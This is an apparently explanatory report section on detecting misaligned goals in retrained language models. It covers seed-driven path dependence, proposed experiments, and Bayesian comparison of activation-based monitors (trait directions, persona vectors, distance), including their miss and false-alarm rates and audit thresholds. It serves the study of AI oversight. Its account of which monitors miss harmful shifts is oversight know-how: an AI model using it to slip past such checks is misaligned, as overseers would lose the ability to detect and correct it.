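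Chance can determine which rule a model follows, as it did in the hundred fine-tuned BERT models described earlier. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tracked how clusters of models with different rules develop during training on a paraphrase task. Some models near the edge of a cluster moved to the larger cluster late in training, but those near the centre became more firmly settled in their own. The researchers infer that early training can reveal whether a model will end up following a particular shortcut.

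*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which studies how small changes to the initial weights grow during training, cites a similar finding that training becomes stable to noise after an early unstable period. However, Fehlauer and colleagues found late convergence in larger language models, which suggests that path dependence could weaken with size, at least for predictions of ordinary text. Two models that predict text similarly could still pursue different goals in rare situations.

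Three experiments would help settle the question for goals:

1. Train many runs from different seeds and test each in situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions. Seeds settle goals if competent models fall into groups that pursue different ones, as some small maze agents did.
2. Test saved checkpoints to find out whether the goal in the middle of training predicts the final one.
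3. Halfway through training, add a few examples that favour one goal, then continue as before. If the effect persists, early events matter. If it fades, the rest of training probably determines the result.

Even if the random seed determines a model's goals, the distance between two models' representations can't identify which one is misaligned. Distance is symmetric, so the misaligned model could be the old one or the new one. Strong path dependence is therefore a reason to test the goals of every run separately, including runs whose differences fall within the seed baseline.

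### Similar representations do not certify alignment

An evaluator can also make the opposite error of treating a high similarity score as proof that a model is safe. In the invented example, similarity stayed high in 50% of misaligned retrainings and 60% of aligned ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so a high score reduces the probability of misalignment only from 1% to 0.83%.

We can compare alarms using the error rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured. The table starts from 1% and assumes those rates apply to the model in question.

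| What the monitor reads | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 33% | 0.02% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 0.05% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 28% | 0.25% |

A model that triggers no alarm has about a 1 in 400 chance of being misaligned under the distance-only monitor, compared with 1 in 5,400 under the seven-trait monitor. Measuring only distance can miss a model whose representations shift in a harmful way but not very far.

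A close match is also reassuring only if the old model was aligned, since the new one may have inherited its faults.

### The costs of false alarms and misses

Whether a probability of 1.2% or 33% justifies further work depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of acting when the model is sound, and M the cost of failing to act when it is misaligned. Acting has the lower expected cost if the probability of misalignment is greater than

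F / (F + M)

The costs in this table are invented, with M set at £10 million.

| Action | Cost if the model is sound | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Run more behavioural tests | £10,000 | 0.1% |
| Carry out a full audit, including interventions on activations | £500,000 | 4.8% |
| Withdraw the model and retrain it | £8 million | 44% |

The drop in similarity raised the probability of misalignment from 1% to 1.2%. Both probabilities justify more behavioural tests, so the drop doesn't change what the evaluator should do. After the alarm, the probability is 33%, which justifies an audit but not withdrawal. If the audit then produced independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability would rise to 83%, which would justify withdrawal.

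The harm from each kind of error can also guide the choice of monitor. Among 10,000 models, 100 of them misaligned, the distance-only monitor would miss 24 and raise 198 false alarms, while the evil persona vector would miss about 4 and raise about 2,500. If these were the only monitors available, the persona vector would be the better choice if a miss were more than about 115 times as harmful as a false alarm, as it easily might be for a model with access to dangerous tools.

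False alarms also use up attention. In the AuditBench experiments, one tool altered models' activations to make them more honest, but their outputs often included false confessions of misalignment. The investigator followed these false leads, and on one group of models its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than with conversation alone. An evaluation team that has to explain every drop in similarity could also miss the change that matters.

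Reducing misses without causing more false alarms usually requires more data. Kaplan's behavioural test used 30 questions per trait, and he calculated the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time. Detecting the same drift 95% of the time would take roughly 50 questions per trait.
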